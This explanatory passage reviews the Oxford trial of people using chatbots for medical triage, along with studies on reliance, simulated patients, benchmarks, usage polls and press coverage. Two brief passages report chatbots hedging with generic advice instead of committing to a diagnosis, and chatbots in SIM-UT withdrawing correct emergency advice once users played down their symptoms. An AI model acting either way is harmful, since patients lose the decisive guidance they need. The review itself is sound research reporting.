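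According to data that an OpenAI spokesperson gave the New York Times, ChatGPT now asks follow-up questions about six times as often as an earlier version did. Without the starting rate, this could mean a rise from 2% to 12% of replies or from 15% to 90%. The figure also doesn't show whether ChatGPT asks the right questions.

Two larger tests suggest that choosing the right questions is still difficult for LLMs. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), which used simulated patients, most models missed past medical history more often than any other information. The models in the vomiting case missed the same kind of fact. The models in *AIPatient Arena* also often failed to follow up unclear answers. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) examines 943 consultations in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat or Gemini 2.5 Flash got the diagnosis wrong. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered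 decisive, and this happened more often when patients described their symptoms vaguely. In 40%, the model gathered enough information but then hedged or gave generic advice about further tests instead of committing to a diagnosis.

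## How users chose among the chatbots' suggestions

Users often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even when a chatbot had mentioned it. Across the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations on average, but fewer than 34.5% of users' answers contained one. Chatbots working alone had named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, so the share fell by 26 percentage points in conversations with users, then by at least another 34 points in the users' answers.

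### Precision before and after the choice

Bean and colleagues judged the suggestions by their precision, the share of named conditions that were on the doctors' list. If a chatbot tells the student with the headache that the cause could be meningitis, sinusitis or eye strain, and only meningitis is on the list, the chatbot's precision is one in three. A user who writes down only meningitis has a precision of 100%, and one who writes down only eye strain has 0%. Users who picked one of the three at random would average one in three, the same as the chatbot. Comparing a user group's precision with that of its chatbot therefore gives an idea of whether the users chose better than chance.

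The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct (95% confidence interval 32.3% to 35.9%). Users settled on an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct (36.3% to 41.4%). The intervals don't overlap, so users probably chose slightly better than chance.

This small improvement is a little uncertain because two of the paper's results are slightly inconsistent. With a precision of 38.7%, 100 answers containing 133 conditions would include about 51 correct ones. But the paper also gives ranges for the number of relevant conditions each group named per answer, and the midpoints for the chatbot users average about 44 per 100 answers. That would be a precision of 33%, no better than the chatbots' own. The researchers may have averaged the precision of individual answers, which gives an answer with one condition as much weight as an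 answer with four. GPT-4o, which they used to count the conditions, may also have split up some answers differently from the program that scored them.

### How many users took up a correct suggestion

If every correct answer came from a user whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, the share of those users who reported one was at most:

34.5% / 68.6% ≈ 50%

The true share is probably lower, because some people will have named a relevant condition that never came up in their conversation. If a fifth of the users whose chatbots missed the relevant conditions thought of one themselves, they would account for about six of the 34.5 percentage points. About 41% of the other users would then have taken up a correct suggestion.

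Some users who left out a relevant condition named in their conversation may have been following the chatbot's advice. The count covered any condition named in a conversation, whether the chatbot had suggested it or played it down. A chatbot that wrote "this is unlikely to be meningitis" could therefore count as having mentioned a relevant condition, and a user who believed it would leave meningitis out.

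The trial's scoring did not penalize wrong guesses, so users would have done best by listing every condition the chatbot mentioned. They would have been right about 69% of the time. This would be a poor way to deal with a real illness, since a patient can't act on every possibility at once. Users weren't simply accepting everything they read, since they would then have reached that score.

### Why users dropped correct suggestions

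Bean and colleagues partly blame the chatbots for offering several options and leaving the user to choose between them. Their website says that chatbots "often combined good and poor recommendations". The chatbots offered only 2.21 conditions on average, but a layperson may have no good way to choose even between two. If a chatbot mentions both migraine and meningitis, the user needs to know how to tell them apart, which is the kind of knowledge they went to the chatbot for.

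Ranking the options did little to help specialists. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* gave some of its 101 radiologists five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they followed it 63% to 80% of the time. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation followed wrong ones 25% to 31% of the time. A third format, which set out the reasoning step by step, raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with having no AI. Some of that gain came from better advice, since GPT-4's first choice was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 65% with the ranked list. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect.

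In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), an exploratory study in urban India, participants found a chatbot less credible when it offered choices, and took short, directive answers as a sign of competence. Users might therefore prefer a chatbot that sounds sure but is wrong to one that says it can't tell two conditions apart.

Users may also have considered more conditions than they wrote down. They were paid a flat fee to fill in a form, so they may well have typed only the main one. This could account for a good part of the drop from 69%, and it would be the least worrying explanation, because the information would still have reached the user. But it doesn't easily explain why the control group did better, since its members answered the same question for the same pay.

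Users may also have distrusted the chatbots. Bean and colleagues suggest that even occasional errors could lead people to disregard a chatbot's advice. One British user was told to ring the Australian emergency number, which was a good reason to doubt the rest of what the chatbot said. People may be wary from the start, too. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, reports experiments in which people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's. The trial's paper doesn't compare users who saw an obvious mistake with those who didn't, but the researchers have published the conversations, so someone could.

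Other users seem to have trusted the chatbot for poor reasons. Two appeared to treat it like a person when asked to justify their choices, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Two users are too few to show how common this was. A chatbot's apparent confidence is a bad guide, according to *But it sounded confident*, a 2026 experiment that varied the accuracy and tone of medical advice. Participants generally rated the chatbot as confident even when its wording was tentative. They were fairly good at recognising accurate advice but missed some errors, particularly when the condition was ambiguous or seemed harmless.

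Closed questions could affect which suggestion users chose, as well as the conversation. Someone who asks whether stress is to blame already has a theory, and a chatbot that answers "yes, possibly" before listing other causes makes it easier to settle on that theory without considering the others. The paper doesn't report how often users ended up with the theory they started with.

Each of these explanations could be true of different people, but the trial wasn't designed to separate the explanations. Participants gave no answer before using the chatbot, so nobody can tell whether a user with a wrong answer had rejected good advice, accepted bad advice or never changed their mind.

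### Confidence and willingness to recommend

Participants were more confident when their answers were right, so they had some sense of how well they were doing. But GPT-4o users named relevant conditions less often than the control group did, and were about as confident.

In the survey afterwards, participants rated their trust in LLMs and how likely they would be to recommend them to family and friends. GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs for medical use. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the difference most likely came from using GPT-4o, even though using it had brought no measurable benefit. This willingness to recommend LLMs also makes it less likely that distrust was the main reason GPT-4o users dropped good suggestions. People may value a chatbot's immediate, polite replies about their own problem without being able to tell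 whether the advice is good.

This is a reason for caution about surveys in which users say that chatbots help them. For example, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026) reports a survey of 546 Chinese adults who had consulted AI about their symptoms. Those who thought more highly of the AI's explanations were also more likely to say that it helped them judge how serious their symptoms were. The survey didn't check whether their judgments were correct, and the Oxford results suggest that people can believe a chatbot helped them and still judge wrongly.

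### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

Participants in the trial did not give an answer before they saw the chatbot's suggestions. In experiments on reliance, people answer both before and after they see the AI's advice. Researchers can then measure how often people who were wrong adopt correct advice, and how often people who were right keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

Kopka and colleagues tested ChatGPT and the symptom checker Ada in a German trial. Participants who had chosen the wrong level of care and then saw correct advice from Ada switched to it in only 63 of 170 cases (37%). Those who had chosen correctly and then saw wrong advice kept their own answer in 21 of 29 cases (72%). So laypeople can decide not to follow a good suggestion even when it is the only one they see.

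The same trial shows that participants don't ignore ChatGPT either. Overall accuracy barely changed after they saw its advice, but on cases that needed only self-care it fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. On emergencies it rose from 68.2% to 90.9%, though there were too few of these for the rise to be statistically significant. Participants evidently shifted towards more care, which helps in an emergency but is a mistake for a cold. Patients in real clinics also follow the general direction of a chatbot's advice. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that patients received slightly fewer prescriptions and more tests when they were offered a chatbot whose advice tended to discourage medicines and encourage tests.

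Doctors are better placed to judge what an LLM tells them, but they have trouble with its errors too. For Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, they saw an LLM's answer with passages from the medical literature, judged whether any passage supported it, and could change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. How the physicians treated the advice depended heavily on what they thought of the passages:

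| | Judged a passage supportive | Judged none supportive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician wrong, LLM right: adopted the LLM's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, LLM wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The bottom row shows that physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a wrong answer seemed to have evidence behind it, which is alarming. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without supporting the conclusion, and the physicians often didn't notice. The percentages are rough, because the row contains only 48 decisions and the researchers didn't vary the quality of the passages at random. Still, people often suggest making chatbots safer by having them cite sources, and a layperson would presumably find it harder than a dermatologist to tell whether a source supports the advice.

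Some people rely too little on AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a web experiment with dermatologists, participants who were wrong adopted the AI's correct advice only 10% of the time, while those who were right kept their answers against wrong advice 86% of the time. These doctors would have done better by relying on the AI more, so a general warning to trust AI less would have been wrong for them.

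### Teaching and warning users

In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested whether a short lesson could change how people use ChatGPT for health. They analysed responses from 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT in the past six months and had no university education. One group watched an animation about ChatGPT's limits and the risks of asking it different questions, another saw the same messages as images, and a control group saw neither.

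Participants then rated whether they would ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try"). For riskier questions, such as interpreting a blood test result, the average was 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. One of these questions, whether to see a doctor about symptoms, was almost exactly what the Oxford participants had to decide. Its averages were 2.39, 2.76 and 3.13. The lessons didn't put people off safer uses, such as learning about a condition. They also increased knowledge of ChatGPT and lowered trust in it.

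This is a good result for a short lesson, but Ayre and colleagues measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not what they did when they felt ill. The lesson also works by steering people away from risky questions. Someone who asks anyway, perhaps because they can't reach a doctor, still has to decide which of the chatbot's suggestions to believe, and lower trust could lead them to reject a correct one.

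Much longer training hasn't solved that problem for doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each worked on six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

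Relying heavily on AI may make its errors harder to spot. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, showed 338 students and 563 online workers a hospital's discharge instructions beside a version written by GPT-4o. Some versions were accurate and others had three important details changed. Participants trusted the accurate versions more, but the difference was smaller among those who said they relied heavily on AI in general. All participants could check the hospital's original text, which a person asking a chatbot about a headache can't do. Putting key passages in bold made no significant difference. The researchers measured people's reliance on AI but didn't assign it, so they can't show that it caused the poorer judgment.

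Generic warnings seem to have only a small effect. In *But it sounded confident*, disclaimers made people somewhat more willing to seek a second opinion, but the effect varied widely by scenario. Showing how uncertain the AI is may not be enough either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants didn't understand where the uncertainty ratings came from, and others simply trusted the AI.

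Warnings about particular answers look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on the judgments of three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The gain would probably be smaller where fewer than half the recommendations are wrong.

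A similar light beside each suggestion could give laypeople a reason to prefer one condition over another, which they lacked in the Oxford trial. But the physicians' cases were complete. If a user doesn't mention that the headache came on suddenly, the three models checking the advice won't have that detail either, and could give "migraine" a green light.

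## Whether exam scores and simulated patients predict results with real users

Bean and colleagues tested three chatbots on 1,298 paid participants over almost eight weeks. Developers often use cheaper tests, such as giving a model medical exam questions or having another LLM play the patient. If either test predicted how real users would do, trials like this one would rarely be necessary. The researchers ran both tests on the same three models and compared the scores with the participants'.

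### Exam questions about the same conditions

For the exam, the researchers used 236 licensing questions from MedQA that mention a condition relevant to one of the ten scenarios. The number of questions per scenario ranged from six for tinnitus to 40 each for pneumonia and anaemia. Before each question, they gave the model five examples with answers to show the format. Three models and ten scenarios make 30 pairs, and for each one the model's exam score can be compared with the score of the people who used that model on that scenario.

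The models mostly reached the exam pass mark of about 60%. Their exam scores were higher than their users' scores for naming conditions in all 30 pairs, and higher than their users' scores for choosing the level of care in 26. Three of the four exceptions involved Command R+ and one Llama 3. In several pairs, the model scored above 80% on the exam while its users scored below 20%.

Exam scores and users' scores were "largely uncorrelated", so a high exam score on a topic was little guide to how well users would do on it. This is more damaging than the exam scores being higher. If they were always 40 points higher, a developer could predict users' scores by subtracting 40.

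The exam questions probably explain part of the mismatch. A licensing question that mentions pneumonia might ask which antibiotic to prescribe, which doesn't help someone decide whether to ring a GP. The scores are also noisy, because one more correct answer on the six tinnitus questions raises the exam score by 17 percentage points, and each user score is based on only about 60 responses. The trial shows that a pass doesn't guarantee that users will do well, but since noise weakens any correlation, it can't show that exam scores have no predictive value.

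*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) avoided the mismatch by giving people and models the same 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement, taken from MMLU, a widely used general benchmark. Online workers answered them with the help of GPT-4o or a small version of Llama 3.1. A model's own accuracy on a question correlated with its users' accuracy at about 0.45. If users had simply matched the model, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94, allowing for chance. GPT-4o's average lead over Llama was 25 points when the models worked alone, but only five to nine points when people used them.

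Chang and colleagues also looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own but a user got wrong after talking to it. GPT-4o had given the user the correct answer in only 36% of those conversations. Users often asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out information that a maths problem depended on. Similarly, the Oxford participant with gallstone pain described it without saying where it was. So even an exam with exactly the right questions can miss problems that arise in conversation.

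### GPT-4o as the patient

Simulated patients should predict results with real users better than exam scores do, because they test a chatbot in conversation. The researchers gave GPT-4o a scenario and the trial's two questions, and told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep its messages fairly short and invent no symptoms. It then talked to one of the three chatbots until it was ready to answer the questions. The researchers ran ten conversations for each pair of chatbot and scenario, or 300 in total.

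The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%. Real users did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2%. The models alone had scored 94.9% on conditions, so the simulation reproduced more than half of the drop seen with real users. A developer would have known from this that something was going wrong in the conversations, but not how badly. On the level of care, the simulated patients did about as well as the models alone (56.3%), so the developer would have seen no problem.

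GPT-4o may have had too much medical knowledge to simulate a patient realistically, since telling it to have none doesn't remove what it learned in training. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) lists several studies with the same problem, including one in which simulated participants answered more accurately than people and others in which simulated pupils and searchers showed a "curse of knowledge". But the simulated patients still failed to identify a relevant condition in about four conversations out of ten, so they weren't simply repeating what GPT-4o had learned.

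The simulated patients also varied far too little to represent different people. In 26 of the 30 pairs, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose wrongly. If each had been right 43% of the time, like the trial's participants overall, ten identical results would occur in about one pair in 260.

### What the slopes mean

To see whether the simulation at least identified the cases that people find hard, the researchers fitted a straight line for each chatbot through ten points, one per scenario:

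users' accuracy = *a* + *b* × simulated patients' accuracy

The slope *b* is how much users' accuracy rises, on average, for each extra point of simulated accuracy. If simulated patients do 20 points better on gallstones than on anaemia, a slope of one means that real users would also do 20 points better on gallstones, on average. The simulation could still be too optimistic overall, but a developer could correct for that using *a*. With a slope of zero, the simulated scores would not help predict which cases users get right.

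The ranges below are 95% intervals. The correlations don't appear in the article, but they can be estimated from the slopes and their intervals if the researchers calculated those intervals with the ordinary formula for ten points.

| Chatbot | Slope, level of care | Correlation | Slope, conditions | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.7 | −0.01 ± 0.34 | 0.0 |
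| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.6 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.4 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | 0.4 | −0.01 ± 0.51 | 0.0 |

Bean and colleagues call the simulated scores for the level of care "only weakly predictive". That is right if someone wants to read users' accuracy straight off the simulation, but the correlations are stronger than the slopes suggest. The slope depends on how widely each set of scores is spread:

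*b* = correlation × (spread of users' scores ÷ spread of simulated scores)

Simulated scores that are nearly all 0% or 100% have a standard deviation of about 50 points. If users' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, even a perfect correlation would give a slope of only 0.4. The simulation may therefore have predicted fairly well which cases people would find hard, while greatly exaggerating the differences between them.

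These results are uncertain because there were only ten scenarios. The correlation of 0.7 for GPT-4o could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.9. It could also arise because some cases are easier for both real and simulated users, even if the simulated conversations don't resemble real ones. The estimates for conditions show no sign that the simulation was useful, but the interval for Command R+ includes a slope of 0.5.

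All six intervals for the slope are well below one, and the highest reaches 0.62. The trial is good evidence against treating a simulated score as an estimate of how real users will do, and weaker evidence that simulated and real scores are unrelated. It also can't show whether a simulation would pick the better of two chatbots, which is often what a developer wants to know, because it tested only three chatbots and their users chose the right level of care about equally often.

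### Whether a better simulation could work

The researchers simulated the patients with one prompt and one model. They adapted the prompt from what they considered the best existing method, so this was a fair test of common practice at the time. It doesn't show that simulation can't work, because a different model, or a prompt that made the patient forgetful, might have given other results.

The choice of LLM to play the user affects results in customer service, where researchers have compared simulated and real users more thoroughly. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent that handles orders and returns for an online shop. Changing only the LLM that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. When people did a selection of the tasks, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on those it had always failed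 in simulation. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, its success rate with people was 39.0%. As in the Oxford trial, the simulation exaggerated the difference between easy and hard cases. The simulated customers also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 airline and retail tasks. It scored each simulator from 0 to 100 for how closely its behaviour, results and ratings matched those of the participants. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. A more capable LLM wasn't necessarily a more realistic customer. GPT-4o, which the Oxford trial used to simulate patients, scored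 71.2 overall but only 31.5 for communication style, where people scored 87.4. The simulators were too cooperative and tended to give all the relevant information at the start. A simulated patient that did this would hide a common problem in the Oxford conversations, which was that opening messages were incomplete.

Training a simulator on real conversations looks more promising. Chang and colleagues first had GPT-4o play the user without training it for the role. Its accuracy on each question had a correlation of about 0.4 with real users' accuracy. The chatbots' own scores when given the questions directly were better predictors (0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama). The simulator overestimated users' accuracy because it didn't make their mistakes. After it was trained on the conversations for 60% of the questions, its correlations on the rest were 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama. Compared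 with using the chatbot's own score, this was a clear improvement for GPT-4o but a small one for Llama. The test questions came from the same subjects as the training questions, and the chatbots were the same two, so the training might not carry over to a new chatbot.

### Newer medical tests

In August 2026, two of the researchers who coined the term "preformulation gap" published *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a test in which the patient's information arrives in stages. It has 500 cases, built from existing medical conversations and patient questions, with 1,059 stages in total. At each stage, the chatbot should ask for more information, suggest self-care or monitoring, recommend non-urgent care, or recommend urgent care.

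For example, a user might write only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The chatbot should ask questions and give a brief safety warning. If the user then reports weakness on one side, it should send them to emergency care. If they had skipped a meal and soon recovered, self-care might be enough. A test that supplies all these details at the start can't show whether a chatbot would give advice before asking for them.

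Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 held-out stages. The models took the right action 33% to 52% of the time, and 46% to 64% when told to be brief, safe and action-oriented. They did particularly poorly when the right action was to ask for more information, which they did only 19.0% of the time, or 33.5% with the instruction. Most often, they recommended a non-urgent appointment instead.

On the public part of the test, the models with the instruction averaged 73.9% accuracy at the last stage of each case, when all the information was available, but got every stage right in only 34.9% of cases. Scoring only the final recommendation would have hidden many earlier mistakes, any of which could have ended a real conversation.

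CARE-Bench still differs from a real conversation. GPT-5.5 rewrote the source material into stages, which people then reviewed. The patient's next message is the same whatever the chatbot replies, so asking a good question gets the chatbot no extra information. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the cases assume cooperative patients, and they recommend comparing the cases with real patients' messages. The test also stops at the chatbot's advice, so it can't detect users dropping a correct suggestion, as many did in the Oxford trial.

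Other researchers have made simulated patients more varied and more difficult. In *VeriSim* (2026), simulated patients who communicated less clearly lowered the models' accuracy by about 15 to 25 percentage points. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 lost 16.6 points. In the Oxford trial, its predecessor, Llama 3, named a relevant condition 32 points less often in conversations with real users than when it was given the full scenario. The cases and scoring differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that making simulated patients communicate less clearly doesn't necessarily make them as difficult for a model as real users.

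In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that helps people choose an antidepressant. Their simulated patients differed in how well they understood medical language and whether they were cooperative, distracted or hostile. The chatbot matched what patients said to the correct medical term first time in 81.9% of cases when their health literacy was proficient and 47.6% when it was limited, a difference that an average over all patients would have hidden.

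In *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a system that follows medical flowcharts by asking yes-or-no questions. They report 99.10% accuracy on 37,200 synthetic replies, some of them brief, vague or off-topic, but they counted a response as acceptable unless the system moved on when it shouldn't have. With vague replies, the system was both certain and correct only 23.5% of the time and would usually have asked again. Asking again is safe, but a real person might give up after the third repeated question, and synthetic replies can't show how many would.

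Researchers have mostly checked whether these simulators play their parts convincingly. For *DischargeBench* (2026), two emergency physicians talked to 48 simulated patients and rated whether each one's personality, education and memory matched its description. Shawon and colleagues found that 96.6% of the medical facts their simulated patients mentioned were accurate, but recruited no human participants. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* used a simulator that clinicians had earlier found consistent with its written cases. A simulated patient could pass all these checks and still make better decisions than real people do. Of the medical simulations described here, only the Oxford one was compared with the decisions of real users.

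Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026), in *SIM-UT*, came closer to real users by basing their simulated ones on conversations with three health chatbots in India, Kenya and South Africa. Local experts revised the simulated users until they seemed representative. These users often played down their symptoms, and the chatbots then withdrew correct emergency advice. One told a woman 32 weeks pregnant, whose baby was moving less, that feeling a couple of small movements "can be normal". In Kenya, the chatbot initially kept to its emergency advice in only two of nine such scenarios, but did so in all nine after the developers made changes. Mittal and several co-authors work for the company behind the method or for organisations connected with the chatbots. Nobody compared the results with what happened to real patients.

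Developers can use a simulation to find faults like this one even if its patients aren't representative of real users. The chatbot's reply to the pregnant woman would be dangerous whoever typed the message, and developers can fix it without knowing how many patients would write the same thing. But they need to know how common such messages are before they use a simulation to estimate how often a chatbot will fail, or to declare it safe.

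Running the same chatbots with real and simulated users would directly test whether results with one predict results with the other. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) describes this approach in another field, with five AI interviewers each questioning people and simulated participants on the same three topics. The Oxford researchers published their medical scenarios and 1,800 real conversations. Anyone with a new simulator can therefore check whether its patients leave out as much in their opening messages as the participants did, and whether they drop as many correct suggestions at the end. Developers who train a simulator on those conversations would have to keep some scenarios aside for the test, and with only ten scenarios, they would soon need new trials with real people.

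## How the study was received as health use of chatbots grew

Bean and colleagues wrote in their introduction that one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. The figure came from a 2024 poll and was out of date by the time the paper appeared. KFF (2026), the American health policy organisation that ran the poll, asked again in May 2026 and found that the share had risen from 17% to 29%.

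### How many people ask, and about what

An earlier KFF poll (2026) of 1,343 US adults, conducted in February and March, found that 32% had used a chatbot in the past year for information or advice about their physical or mental health. Far more had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%). Many search engines now show AI-written summaries, so the 32% probably understates how many people read health information written by AI.

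OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), published in early January, reported from the company's own data that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about healthcare, and that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users did so each week. Days later the company put the weekly number at over 230 million for "health and wellness", and by late July at over 300 million, a rise of about 30% in six and a half months. These totals presumably include people who ask about things like running plans, so they don't measure how many people seek medical advice. AAP misreported the figure of 230 million people a week as 230 million questions a day.

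The same January document cites an OpenAI survey in which three in five American adults had used AI for their health in the past three months. That is nearly twice the share KFF found over a full year. The two surveys may have asked about different things, since "health or healthcare" can include a question about billing. KFF's figure seems more reliable, because KFF describes its sample in detail and doesn't sell a chatbot.

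In KFF's March poll, 16% of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care, which is close to the Oxford trial's main question. They made up more than half of the 29% who had used AI for physical health. Among all adults, 27% had used it to look up symptoms or conditions, 19% to explain test results or diagnoses, and 19% to understand or compare treatments.

Hua and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five involved personal symptoms or discussion of a condition. This gives a different impression from the poll, but the two findings are compatible because the poll counts people rather than conversations. Someone who asks about chest pain once and about protein every week counts as a symptom user in a yearly poll, even though most of their conversations are about food.

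### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI announced a dedicated health product on 7 January 2026, a month before the trial appeared in print. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space within ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records, Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal. They can ask about recent test results there, prepare for an appointment or compare insurance plans. OpenAI says it keeps these conversations separate from others and doesn't train its foundation models on them. A small group of early users got access first, and people in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area were not eligible.

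The launch page says that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and supports medical care without replacing it. OpenAI's other publicity makes that limit less clear. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* tells the story of Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision, which the family blamed on fatigue. When Santoso typed in the symptoms, ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke, and her mother then went to hospital. Santoso was using ChatGPT for triage, which is nearly the same task that the Oxford participants had.

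Anthropic also launched a health product, Claude for Healthcare, in January, according to Science News, and KFF notes that several technology companies now invite people to connect or upload their medical records. About 13% of US adults told KFF that they had entered personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes, into an AI tool.

On 23 July, OpenAI opened the health features to adults across the United States. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside the dedicated space, while people were planning meals or talking about something else. Tests of the dedicated space alone would have missed most of these conversations. ChatGPT can now draw on a user's connected records in any conversation, if the user allows it.

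Connecting chatbots to medical records could fix part of what went wrong in the Oxford conversations. A record can show that someone who is vomiting has diabetes, even if they don't think to mention it. But no record shows that a headache began suddenly in a cinema an hour ago, or that tonight's stomach pain is on the upper right side. The user still has to supply those details, or the chatbot has to ask for them.

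### What the researchers said about their own trial

Bean and colleagues conclude that none of the three models was "ready for deployment in direct patient care", and that their work gives only a "lower bound" on performance. If that means people using newer models can't do worse, the term is too strong, because the researchers leave open whether better models would help real users.

The Oxford press release was blunter, with the subheading "Study finds AI chatbots less helpful than search engines for medical advice". That is a fair summary of the result for naming conditions, but not for the level of care. The control group could also use sources other than search engines.

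On their group's website, Bean and colleagues write that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off "using online searches or their own judgment". The researchers let the control group choose its method, and most of its members looked something up. No group had to rely on its own judgment alone, so the trial can't show whether people who consult nothing do better or worse than people with a chatbot.

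Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the study, made the most widely repeated remark when she said in the press release that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". This is reasonable as a doctor's opinion of the three models from 2024, but the trial didn't measure how far the chatbots fell short of a doctor, because no participant consulted one. Her warning that asking an LLM about symptoms "can be dangerous" fits GPT-4o's advice to rest in a dark room, but the paper doesn't report how often the chatbots gave advice that bad.

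A few weeks later, Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026) took a milder tone in *AI in primary care*, the BJGP Life commentary that blamed a failure of communication. They call claims of readiness "premature" but add that this doesn't mean such systems should never be used. Three of the four authors had worked on the trial. They think LLMs currently work best for secretarial tasks such as drafting notes and referral letters or summarising long records. The Oxford trial tested none of these tasks, so the case for them has to rest on other evidence. Payne seems to have held the same view throughout. In July 2025, when the study was still a preprint, she told Blackburn that AI could have a role in healthcare, "but not as a physician".

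### How news reports retold it

Reuters stayed close to the paper, reporting that AI did not help patients make better decisions than other methods such as an internet search. The text of AFP's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) is similar, but its headline is about the quality of the advice. The trial's main results are about what people decided, and people can decide badly after good advice. A relevant condition came up in more than two-thirds of conversations.

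AFP also changed the headache case. In the scenario, the student is at the cinema with friends. In the press release, he develops the headache "after a night out with friends", and in AFP's version it is "a headache after a night out drinking". AFP's wording suggests a hangover, which makes a dark room and painkillers sound like sensible advice. Neither the participants nor GPT-4o had drinking as an explanation for the headache.

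Gudge's BBC article, *Using AI for medical advice 'dangerous', study finds*, presented Payne's warning as a finding of the research. The headline of 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* matches the wording on the researchers' website. AAP went furthest, writing that chatbots "can provide deadly medical advice". The dark-room reply could have been deadly if a real patient had followed it, but nobody in the trial was ill. Apart from "deadly" and "bad health advice", most of the strong language in the coverage also appears in the researchers' own statements or publications.

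*LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (Nature Asia, 2026), a press release from the study's publisher, Springer Nature, uses the cautious "may not" where others wrote "does not". It also wrongly says that each participant received ten scenarios, when nobody completed more than two.

The journal has corrected the paper once, in April 2026. *Publisher Correction* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) replaced a wrong number on the vertical axes of one chart and changed no results.

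### Clinicians and other researchers

Sumant Ranji, a hospital doctor who directs a centre for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, considered the Oxford trial in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, together with a test from Mount Sinai in New York in which ChatGPT Health often underrated emergencies. He wrote that, for now, patients "should not use publicly available LLMs for diagnostic or triage advice". The critic Gary Marcus cites the Oxford trial among other studies in a post titled *Please don’t trust your chatbot for medical advice*.

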